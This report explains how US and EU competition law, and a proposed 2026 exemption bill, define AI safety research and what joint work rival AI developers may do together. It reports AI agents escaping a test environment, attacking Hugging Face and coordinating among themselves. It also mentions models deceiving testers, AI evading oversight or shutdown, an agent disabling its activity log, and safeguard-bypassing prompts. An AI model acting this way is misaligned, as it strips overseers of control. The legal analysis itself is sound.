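# How laws, industry bodies and grant programmes define AI safety research, and what the definitions allow rival developers to do together

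## Why the definition matters and how definitions are written

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Much of it takes place inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete to build and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models. These rivals have reasons to do some of the work together. Each may miss a flaw in its own model that outsiders would spot, and a company that spends extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on those already on the market. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2026) raises the possibility that they left out unreleased models because working on them together seemed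 too likely to attract regulators' attention.

Statutes, industry charters and grant programmes describe safety research in different words. Developers who want to cooperate need to be able to tell from those descriptions whether their joint work avoids capability-enhancing research, and whether competitors may lawfully agree to do it together. Research is capability-enhancing if it makes a model better at tasks in general, whatever the researchers intended.

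### Why competitors who do research together face antitrust law

Antitrust law protects competition between companies. The main U.S. provision on agreements is section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Read literally, section 1 would forbid many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court has long applied it only to unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in its review of agreements to slow AI development.

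Courts mostly use one of two tests to decide what is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement once the plaintiff has proved that the agreement exists. The court considers neither the agreement's actual effects nor its business justifications, according to a speech by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers. This rule applies to price-fixing, bid-rigging and the division of markets, and ordinarily to agreements to restrict output. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, under which they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. According to the FTC, courts also consider whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve those benefits.

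The benefits must be benefits to competition, such as cheaper or better products, which makes joint safety work harder to justify. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let the society defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. One antitrust expert polled in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reads the case as arguably barring courts from offsetting lost competition with gains in safety. Developers can still argue that a safer model is a better product, but that argument fits joint testing much better than an agreement to hold a product back.

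The FTC and the Department of Justice both enforce the federal antitrust laws, but only the Department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents or enforce their own states' laws. According to the FTC, most antitrust suits are brought by businesses and individuals seeking damages. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), a plaintiff who wins recovers three times the loss plus a reasonable attorney's fee. Congress meant this to encourage private suits, and a Department of Justice paper on private enforcement quotes the Supreme Court's description of such plaintiffs as "private attorneys general". Four chatbot subscribers brought a suit of this kind in September 2026 over an alleged pact to slow development, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

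Agency guidance, in which enforcers explain how they will treat some kind of conduct, gives only partial reassurance, because so many parties can sue and the guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A statutory exemption, which takes defined conduct outside antitrust liability, gives much more, and members of Congress introduced a bill to create one for AI security risks in July 2026. But how much conduct an exemption protects depends on how the statute defines it.

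How much protection developers need is disputed. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) concedes that most forms of safety collaboration would probably survive the rule of reason. He worries that companies under commercial pressure will still avoid lawful work because a lawsuit costs too much, even if they win. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks that much of this work is already lawful, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests.

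### Joint research, exchange of information and coordinated delay

Felstead lists seven forms of collaboration, from joint testing to agreed pauses. People call all of them safety collaboration, but they carry very different legal risks, and only some are research in the ordinary sense.

Joint research means that developers investigate something together. They might design tests for dangerous behaviour, attack each other's models to find weaknesses, pool computing power for safety experiments or build a model that serves only as a test subject. Courts would normally judge such a venture under the rule of reason.

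In an exchange of information, each company shares what it already knows, such as a report of an accident or near miss, a method of evaluation, or a technique that made a model harder to misuse. The legal danger is that companies may also share competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs or release plans, which helps rivals align their conduct even if they never agree to do so. Felstead adds a difficulty peculiar to this industry, which is that a competitor with access to an unreleased model may be able to infer market-sensitive facts from the model itself. A team could therefore learn roughly what a rival is about to sell even if their messages never mentioned prices or dates.

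Coordinated delay is an agreement between developers to slow or postpone training, testing or release. It may rest on research, but its purpose is to restrain what the parties do. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, in which developers stop work on a type of model after one such model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. If each developer pauses voluntarily, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. If developers contract with one another to pause, a court may well treat the contract as an output restriction and apply the per se rule. If they instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, whose report of a failure at any company obliges the others to stop, Felstead sees a respectable argument for the rule of reason, provided that the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no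 discretion. If a law requires the pause, complying with it does not break antitrust law. The developers' legal position therefore depends on whether they agreed with each other to stop and on who decides when they must.

Holland & Knight write that a court will look very differently at a promise to slow down together than at a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. An arrangement can combine both. Developers who write a common test for dangerous capabilities are doing research, but if they also promise not to release any model that fails it, they have agreed on a condition for delay. The word "standard" can cover both the test and the promise.

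The line between lawful and unlawful collaboration is therefore different from the line between safety and capabilities work. A coordinated delay may be unlawful even if it serves only safety, while joint work that enhances capabilities may be lawful, because better products are a benefit that the rule of reason recognises. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI), which generally favours strong enforcement, accepts that collaboration among rivals can bring better goods to market faster, but warns that it can also mask per se violations. Antitrust lawyers worry that joint research will reduce the number of independent rivals. Guidelines that the FTC and the Department of Justice issued in 2000 presumed a research venture lawful if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes, a condition that Felstead doubts the leading AI developers could meet. A definition that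 excludes capability-enhancing work addresses a different worry, that a safety partnership will become a way to speed up AI development.

That exclusion is hard to apply because some techniques are dual-use, meaning they both reduce a risk and improve a model's performance or usefulness. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less likely to help with a crime and better at following paying customers' everyday instructions.

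### Three ways to write the definition

Suppose that two rival developers set up a joint laboratory and ask a lawyer to write down what it may do. A purpose-based definition admits work because of the aim for which people do it:

> The Laboratory may carry out any research whose purpose is to prevent or reduce severe harm from AI models.

A topic-list definition admits work because its subject is on a list of risks or research areas:

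> The Laboratory may carry out research on these subjects only: deception by AI models; the misuse of AI models for biological or cyber attacks; methods for inspecting the internal workings of AI models.

An exclusion-based definition sets limits by naming what the parties may not do:

> The Laboratory may carry out any research except work that makes AI models better at tasks in general. Its members may not exchange prices, costs or release plans, or agree on when to train or release a model.

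Suppose the laboratory builds a program that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of deception. The program also turns out to catch ordinary mistakes in computer code, so both companies' coding products improve.

Under the purpose clause, the project is allowed if the laboratory really meant to catch deception. But a company seldom has one purpose. The safety team may have wanted the detector, while the product team, which paid for half of it, wanted fewer bugs. The evidence of their motives sits in the companies' own files, where an outsider will struggle to prove a bad purpose. Even an honest developer may have as much trouble proving its good purpose three years later. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards with safety as a pretext. Drafters still like purpose clauses because they cover risks that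 nobody has thought of yet. The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft of an antitrust exemption, which Felstead reproduces, protects exchanges "for the purpose of preventing, investigating, or mitigating a frontier model risk".

The project quickly qualifies under the topic list because deception is a listed topic. Nobody has to establish anyone's intentions or ask about the coding products. Lists fail mainly because they become outdated. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. According to Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. The sample list would cover a person who misuses a model for a cyber attack, but it has no entry for agents that organise one among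 themselves. An outdated list can also be too broad, as when a subject that began as a safety problem becomes an ordinary product feature and stays on the list. A respondent to the Chamber's poll preferred guidance to a statute partly because agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend an outdated law.

The exclusion clause needs a test for each thing it excludes. Prices and release dates are easy to identify, but "better at tasks in general" is harder to test. The lawyer would have to say which tasks count, how large a gain matters and whether to judge the project when it starts or once its results are in. Read strictly, the clause would exclude the deception detector and much other work that makes models more reliable. If it were read loosely, to exclude only work that serves no safety aim at all, it would exclude almost nothing, because researchers can usually name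 some risk that their work reduces. The loose reading would also make the test depend on purpose again. Even exclusions for commercial data can depend on purpose. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal statute on joint ventures, withholds protection from exchanges of cost and price information only where the venture does not reasonably require them.

### Burden of proof, later use and doubtful cases

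Two laboratories with identical clauses can have very different amounts of freedom, because three features outside the wording matter as much as the wording.

The burden of proof differs between the rule of reason and an exemption. Under the rule of reason, as set out by the Supreme Court in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show harm to competition. If it does, the defendant must show a benefit, and the plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. A developer that relies on an exemption usually has to prove that its conduct fits. If the exemption has a purpose clause, the burden of proof may decide the case, since whoever must prove the purpose will often fail.

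All three sample clauses govern what the laboratory investigates, but none of them restricts later use, so a member could put the deception detector into a coding product the next day. A further clause could limit members to using results for assessing and reducing risk, which would deal with dual-use techniques more directly than any description of the research. That clause would be difficult to police, because engineers cannot forget what they have learned. It would also create an antitrust problem, because two competitors who promise each other not to improve their products with a new technique have agreed to limit what they sell.

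Someone has to decide doubtful cases. If the developers' own lawyers do it, the definition is about as strict as the developers want it to be. An independent auditor or a government agency can decide before the work begins, whereas a court usually decides long afterwards. The Department of Justice already offers to review proposed conduct, after which it may say that it does not presently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say. Felstead points out that even the favourable answer states only a present intention, and that the fear of a non-answer may have kept AI developers from asking. There is little general guidance at the moment. The Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and opened a public inquiry on a replacement in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*.

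### What texts, studies and disputes can show

Statutes, charters and grant calls show what developers may do on paper, including who decides and what happens to the results. They cannot show whether two careful readers would classify the same project the same way. Studies that ask people to tell safety research from capabilities research can test this, but participants seldom have money at stake and so have little reason to stretch a category. Lawsuits and public disputes show how a definition holds up when someone gains by reading it broadly or narrowly. However, there are few of them, and a complaint contains a plaintiff's allegations, which a court may later reject.

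## Existing statutes that protect joint research and threat sharing

U.S. federal law already protects joint research ventures between competitors and the sharing of information about cyber threats between them. The European Union also has a regulation for joint research. Lawmakers did not write these laws with AI safety in mind, so developers have to fit their projects into definitions meant for industry in general or for computer security.

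### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and widened it to cover joint production in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*. The amended statute, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, protects joint ventures, which it defines as groups of activities that two or more persons undertake for one or more listed purposes. Each purpose is a kind of technical work, so the partners' aims make no difference. Each row of the table pairs a purpose with a hypothetical safety project and a hypothetical capability project that fit it equally well.

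| Listed purpose | A safety project | A capability project |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical analysis, experimentation or systematic study | Finding out why models deceive their testers | Finding out why larger models reason better |
| Developing or testing basic engineering techniques | A method for inspecting a model's internal workings | A cheaper way to train models |
| Carrying findings into practical application for experiment or demonstration | A prototype monitor for AI agents | A prototype of a stronger agent |
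| Producing a product, process or service, and testing connected with it | A shared service for reporting accidents | A jointly built commercial model |
| Collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information | Pooled reports of near misses | Pooled results of training experiments |

Congress made the Act broad on purpose. The aims stated in its opening words are to promote research and development, encourage innovation and stimulate trade, and a joint project that produced a more capable model would serve all of them. Two developers who wanted legal protection for an ordinary joint research programme would not need to present it as safety research. The Act is somewhat stricter about production. For example, a venture may use existing facilities only to make a new product or technology, but this condition applies regardless of how capable the product is.

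Eight exclusions limit the definition to protect competition. Partners lose protection if they exchange information that the venture does not reasonably require about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution, or about production outside the venture. They also lose it if they divide a market, restrict each other's production outside the venture, or restrict how any of them markets or provides a product, with narrow exceptions for the venture's own output and intellectual property. The same applies if they limit each other's research outside the venture, unless they reasonably need to do so to stop someone misappropriating proprietary information or the venture's results. Excluded activities are not automatically illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to them.

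An agreement to delay training or releasing models falls outside the Act, almost however it is described. A promise to hold back a release restricts how a party provides a product, and a promise to stop training restricts either production or other research. Developers could not bring such a promise within the Act by showing that their venture needed it. The Act lets partners exchange even price information if the venture reasonably requires it, but makes no such exception for restrictions on marketing. If developers combine a common test for dangerous capabilities with a promise not to release any model that fails it, the Act would protect their work on the test but not the promise.

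The exclusion for marketing restrictions also causes problems for partners who want to keep safety results out of their commercial models. A promise never to put the deception detector into a coding product may fall outside the definition, because it restricts what the partners sell. The laboratory could instead own the detector and license it to members for safety uses only, since Congress allowed partners to license intellectual property that the venture develops. The text leaves unclear whether a court would accept such a narrow licence or treat it as a disguised restriction on products. The clause that would best separate safety from capabilities work therefore has less certain protection than the research itself.

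Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws, even if the partners have not notified the government. They must consider "all relevant factors affecting competition", including effects on markets for research and development. Congress did not mention safety among those factors, so a plaintiff could still cite *Professional Engineers* to argue that a lower risk to the public does not make up for lost competition.

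Partners who notify the government also face smaller damages. To qualify, one of them must file the partners' names and the venture's nature and objectives with the Attorney General and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, that identifies the parties and describes the planned work "in general terms". Protection starts on publication, or at the end of the 30 days if there is no notice. After that, a plaintiff who sues and wins recovers only the actual loss, with interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. The partners must file again within 90 days of any change in membership.

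The agencies do not rule on the venture when they are notified of it, and they can still sue. Neither side in a lawsuit may cite the agencies' handling of the filing as evidence that the venture was lawful or unlawful.

The limit on damages applies only to conduct within the scope of the notification, which gives the partners a reason to describe their work broadly. If they notified "research on AI safety", they might have to argue years later over whether that included a detector that now improves a coding product. Describing the work as "research on the behaviour and performance of AI models" would make that dispute unlikely, and nothing in the Act discourages the broader wording. Disputes under this statute are therefore more likely to be about information that the venture did not need, or a side agreement about products, than about whether a project was really safety research.

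The Act also lets a court order a plaintiff to pay the defendants' legal costs if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This partly addresses Felstead's worry that the cost of a lawsuit deters lawful work, but a plaintiff who loses with a serious argument owes the defendants nothing under this rule.

In 2004 Congress extended similar treatment to organisations that write voluntary technical standards. An organisation qualifies only if its procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, so a closed group of leading developers would not qualify. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part, so rivals who used a standards body to agree on a common safety test would still be subject to ordinary antitrust law for their own conduct.

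These protections suit planned projects better than urgent ones. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that notification will generally be unavailable to AI developers because formal contracts do not suit such fast-moving research. Its writers advised the sponsors of the pending federal exemption and support it. Their argument is partly right, because Congress gave rule-of-reason treatment to people "making or performing a contract" for a joint venture, and two engineers who exchange messages about a newly found flaw usually have no contract. The argument is much weaker for a joint laboratory or a shared set of tests, which would need a written agreement anyway.

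### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress and the antitrust agencies have dealt with informal exchange in one field, computer security. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC acknowledged that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats, especially with competitors, because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. In a joint policy statement quoted by Just Security, the agencies said they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. According to an analysis on Mondaq, they meant technical information, such as the signatures defenders use to recognise an attack, and not prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

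As agency guidance, the statement left companies open to private suits, and in December 2015 Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under its antitrust clause, private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a *cyber threat indicator* or a *defensive measure*, or help each other to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, as long as they do so for a *cybersecurity purpose*. The clause depends on the definitions of these terms:

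- A cybersecurity purpose is the purpose of protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability.
- A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information.
- A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify certain things, among them malicious reconnaissance, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control and the harm an incident caused.
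- A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability in a system.

The clause protects an exchange only if it is made for the specified purpose and what is exchanged is on the clause's list. A conversation about prices is therefore unprotected even if its purpose is good, as is the exchange of a genuine indicator for some other reason.

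AI safety work fits best when it concerns a threat to a computer system. If thieves try to copy a developer's model, the details of their method are an indicator, and the developer can share them with a rival. The methods that OpenAI's escaped agents used against Hugging Face in July 2026 would qualify too. Research into why the agents organised an attack fits less well, and a general study of whether models deceive their testers probably does not fit. A prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards is somewhere in between. It looks like a method of defeating a security control, but those safeguards are often meant to protect the public from the model's answers rather than a computer from intruders.

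It is also doubtful that the 2015 Act covers distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. According to Just Security, Chinese laboratories have used deceptive techniques to collect outputs from U.S. models for this purpose. To rely on the Act, a developer would have to show a threat to its systems or to the confidentiality of its information. A breach of its terms of use might not be enough, since Congress excluded actions that solely violate a consumer term of service or licensing agreement. Developers do not seem to trust the Act to protect them here. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

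The 2015 Act does not test whether shared material makes a model more capable, so a filter that blocks malicious prompts can be a defensive measure even if it also makes a product more reliable. Still, the Act leaves far less room for joint capabilities work than the 1993 statute, because it protects exchanges of particular information and help with particular threats, not general research programmes. Congress also specified that the Act does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or future competitive plans. Developers who discussed when to release their next models would be exchanging competitive plans. The proposed exemption for AI security risks follows the structure of the 2015 Act but would also cover coordinated delay.

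Just Security concedes that the 2015 Act may have changed little about what antitrust law allowed. On this view its main benefit was certainty, but that has since weakened. Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. A funding bill revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. On 3 February the president signed another renewal, to 30 September 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the short renewals and occasional lapses made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the law. A further stopgap keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*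 (2026).

The Act was therefore in force at the start of December 2026, but was due to expire within days. The House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would renew it through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the bill would also define AI and address AI that companies deploy strictly for cybersecurity. The House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill in early December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, Roll Call reported in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Congress had previously renewed the Act through spending bills, but it had not agreed on the next one either.

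A lapse does not make sharing illegal. When the Act first expired, Mayer Brown (2025) explained that its protections continue to cover information that companies shared before the expiry date, but not what they share afterwards. Ordinary antitrust law applies to that later sharing. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), says that some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse, but he gives no names or numbers. If he is right, an exemption can fail to keep companies sharing for reasons unrelated to how well Congress drafted the definition.

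### The European Union's exemption for research agreements

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring enough economic or technical benefit and meet certain other conditions. A *block exemption* spares companies from proving case by case that their agreements meet these conditions. The European Commission adopted one for research and development agreements, Regulation 2023/1066, which applies from July 2023 to June 2035.

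The Commission defined research and development much as the U.S. Congress did, by kinds of activity. The definition covers work to acquire know-how about existing or new products, technologies or processes, including theoretical analysis, systematic study, experiments and technical testing. Safety is not a criterion, so a joint project to build a better training method qualifies as readily as one to detect deception.

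Competitors qualify for the Commission's exemption only if their combined share of the relevant product and technology markets is no more than 25 percent when they make the agreement. This limit is a serious obstacle for the leading AI developers, though how serious depends on whether a regulator defines the market as all AI software, general-purpose models or only the most capable of those models. Parties above the limit lose the automatic exemption and have to assess the agreement themselves under Article 101, but exceeding the limit does not by itself make the agreement unlawful. The U.S. statute has no market-share limit, so two dominant developers could qualify as a joint venture under it without qualifying for the European exemption.

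The two systems also treat restrictions on the partners' own research differently. Under the EU regulation, partners may agree not to compete with the joint project while it is running, but they may not stop each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the project ends. The U.S. definition excludes a promise not to compete unless it is reasonably needed to prevent misappropriation. If an agreement contains a restriction the EU regulation forbids, which can also be a limit on output or sales, the entire agreement loses its exemption. In the United States, only the excluded activity loses protection. If the joint laboratory's founding contract included a promise to delay releases, the European partners could therefore lose the automatic exemption for their research as well.

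The agreement must also give all parties full access to the final results, for both further research and commercial use. There are some exceptions, such as when the partners divide the commercial work between them. The Commission wanted to prevent one partner from shutting the others out of a jointly developed technology. A contract that let members use a deception detector only for risk assessment would probably fail the access condition. The standard route to exemption therefore makes it harder to confine dual-use techniques to safety work, and favours their use in products.

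### Agency guidance and business review letters

For 24 years, U.S. companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in April 2000. According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2025), the guidelines covered joint research, production, marketing and information sharing, and included "safety zones" for certain collaborations. Like the statutes' protections, the safety zone for research did not depend on whether the research made anything safer.

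The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, after a three-to-two vote at the FTC. They said the guidelines failed to account for technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). They also cited newer court decisions, according to Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The agencies had earlier withdrawn policy statements on health care that included a safety zone for some exchanges of information (DLA Piper, 2026). None of this changed the law, but companies lost the official explanation of how the agencies scrutinise collaborations. Morgan Lewis's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the agencies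 cautioned that this scrutiny would not change.

In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) asked for public comments to help the agencies consider "reintroducing guidance built on the prior guidelines". Several respondents, including the research organisation RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, urged the agencies to address AI security risks, according to Just Security. The revision was still under way in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts what it should cover (*The Prompt*, 2026). In mid-November experts polled by the Chamber were still asking for guidance on AI safety, and no replacement appears to have come out since. The AI guidance that the Department published on 3 December does not address cooperation between competitors. STL.News's *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as guidance on how prosecutors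 should judge companies' compliance programmes.

New guidance might be modelled on the 2014 statement on cyber threats, which Stanley Woodward, who leads the Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to in September. According to an analysis on Mondaq, that statement is a useful model for sharing technical information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it probably settles nothing about the pace of development or the timing of releases. If the agencies copied it closely, they would mainly reassure developers about the exchanges that are already the safest.

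In the meantime, developers can ask the Department for a business review letter on a particular project, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The applicants describe the project themselves, so in effect they write their own definition of safety research. They could promise to exclude work that enhances capabilities, which might make the project easier for an agency to assess, but antitrust law gives the agency no general reason to demand such a promise.

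The usual complaint is that the answer comes too late. Just Security puts the wait at months in many cases, whereas developers may need to fix a flaw in a model before hostile actors can exploit it. One of the Chamber's experts, who supports the procedure and opposed an exemption, also asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Woodward has said that any leading AI laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". That might speed things up, but a meeting is not a written statement of the Department's intentions. Delay matters less for a joint laboratory that will take a year to set up. But the letter would still cover only the conduct the applicants described, so partners who start by testing each other's models and later decide to train one together would have to ask again.

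## The proposed antitrust exemption for AI security risks

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. Congress introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the Senate, H.R. 9914 in the House) on 23 July 2026. The bill would exempt some cooperation on AI risks from antitrust law. Companies could share information and resources to deal with certain severe risks, and could agree to delay or limit AI systems because of those risks.

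Under the bill, joint work qualifies for the exemption if it relates to one of six listed risks and the companies do it for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk. The bill does not mention capability-enhancing work and limits it only indirectly, through the purpose test and through conditions on what a company may later do with the material it receives.

### The six covered risks

A *covered artificial intelligence security risk* is the potential for AI to do any of the following, at any stage from development to release.

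| Category | What AI might do | How serious it must be |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fall into the hands of a *covered nation*, or an entity it controls, which steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys it | A significant threat to national security |
| B | Help someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Substantial help |
| C | Disrupt or impair critical infrastructure, or make operators lose control of it | A significant impact on security or on national public health or safety must be reasonably likely |
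| D | Reduce the ability of those responsible for an AI system to oversee, evaluate, control or shut it down | A substantial reduction |
| E | Improve AI capabilities autonomously, or substantially help to | A substantial risk of a consequence in A to D |
| F | Be vulnerable to unauthorised access | A substantial risk of a consequence in A to E, or access that a covered nation directs, controls or benefits from |

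The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Just Security.

The sponsors promoted the bill mainly as a defence against distillation. Their one-page summary, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes how Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Category A covers distillation by a covered nation if it seriously threatens national security. Category F covers "systematic querying" designed to distil a model. If a covered nation benefits, developers need not show a threat to national security under F, so they would usually rely on it instead of A. If an American start-up distilled a rival's model, F would apply only if the distillation created a substantial risk of one of the other listed consequences.

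The bill does not define distillation itself. In October, two of its backers, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, introduced another bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Without a definition, much depends on what a customer's queries are "designed" to do, because a company that tests a model with thousands of automated prompts also queries it systematically.

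Category D matters most for safety research. It covers AI that escapes human oversight, including through deception, so it would include both the deception detector and research into why OpenAI's agents organised an attack. It is also the loosest category, because a substantial loss of oversight is enough even if no serious harm is likely. An agent that switches off its activity log to finish a coding task sooner might qualify. Because many methods of controlling models serve both safety and product development, developers could connect much of their ordinary product research to category D without inventing a risk.

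Category E is the only one that concerns gains in capability as such, and it treats them as a danger. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, required only a "reasonable risk" that autonomous improvement would lead to another listed consequence. The July bill requires a "substantial" one. Because it depends on A to D, category E adds no new kind of harm, but it lets developers act earlier. They could show that a current model's part in developing later ones creates a substantial risk of a model helping to build a weapon or escaping control, without having to show that the current model could do either. Such agreements are no longer hypothetical. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the use of AI to speed up AI development as one of his two main reasons for slowing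 the industry down, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

The same category would cover some exchanges of commercially valuable information. To evaluate whether a model can improve AI by itself, researchers must find out how well it designs experiments and writes training code, and which set-up gets the best performance from it. These findings would be useful to a rival that wants to automate its own research.

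The list leaves out many harms that people also discuss as AI safety, such as discrimination, consumer fraud, damage to users' mental health and child sexual abuse material. Companies that wanted to share methods of blocking such material would still be subject to ordinary antitrust law unless a listed risk was also involved.

### Exchange of information and assistance

The bill protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" relating to a covered risk. They must act in good faith and solely to protect against, identify, evaluate, test, analyse, prevent, investigate or mitigate the risk. The Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors, listed only preventing, investigating and mitigating in its 2025 draft. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), summarises the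 bill with those same three verbs. The other five widen the protection considerably, because a company can analyse or test a risk without trying to reduce it, as mitigation requires. Basic research would therefore qualify even if it never produced a safeguard.

*Assistance* includes software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources. Two developers could lend each other engineers, pool chips or exchange training data, which goes well beyond sharing warnings, the activity the sponsors emphasised. For example, they might jointly train a model to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. They could argue that their purpose was to protect against offensive cyber weapons, although they would also get a better coding model.

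The bill would not require a formal contract or prior notice for this kind of cooperation, so it could cover informal messages between engineers, which the 1993 statute on joint ventures probably does not. John Connell, a Google vice president, welcomed the bill in the sponsors' release as a way to "collaborate on much-needed standards and benchmarks", but the drafters mentioned neither. A shared test of whether models help people build biological weapons would count as evaluating a covered risk, while a benchmark of general ability would not. A test of biological knowledge may measure both that risk and general ability.

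The protection for exchanges does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts, or sharing price or cost information. The drafters left out the 2015 cybersecurity Act's bar on exchanging future competitive plans, so a developer that told a rival its planned release date for a dangerous model would not automatically lose protection.

### Coordinated delay

The July bill would also let companies coordinate or agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI, solely to reduce covered risks. The June draft protected only exchanges of information or assistance meant to coordinate such strategies, so it was less clear whether the agreement itself was protected. The sponsors' press release describes limits on the deployment of "high-risk AI models", but the July bill applies to any AI, and to training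 as well as deployment.

Just Security describes two situations in which developers might use this protection. They might all offer their new models only to trusted partners at first, because access to any one of several comparable models could be enough for a Chinese laboratory to distil it. They might also agree to give the government longer than the 30 days in a recent executive order to examine unreleased models.

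Before they begin, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for a reply or get approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long the restriction may last. The Department must keep the notice confidential and may use it only to seek an injunction, so customers who suspected an unlawful agreement would need other evidence. Under the 1993 statute, by contrast, the government publishes a notice of each joint venture.

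The express bar on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts does not apply to coordinated delay. Schiff's one-page summary lists these practices as still illegal but does not mention this exception. The drafters may have made it because an agreement to supply only trusted partners resembles a boycott of everyone else, so the bar could have cancelled the protection for such agreements.

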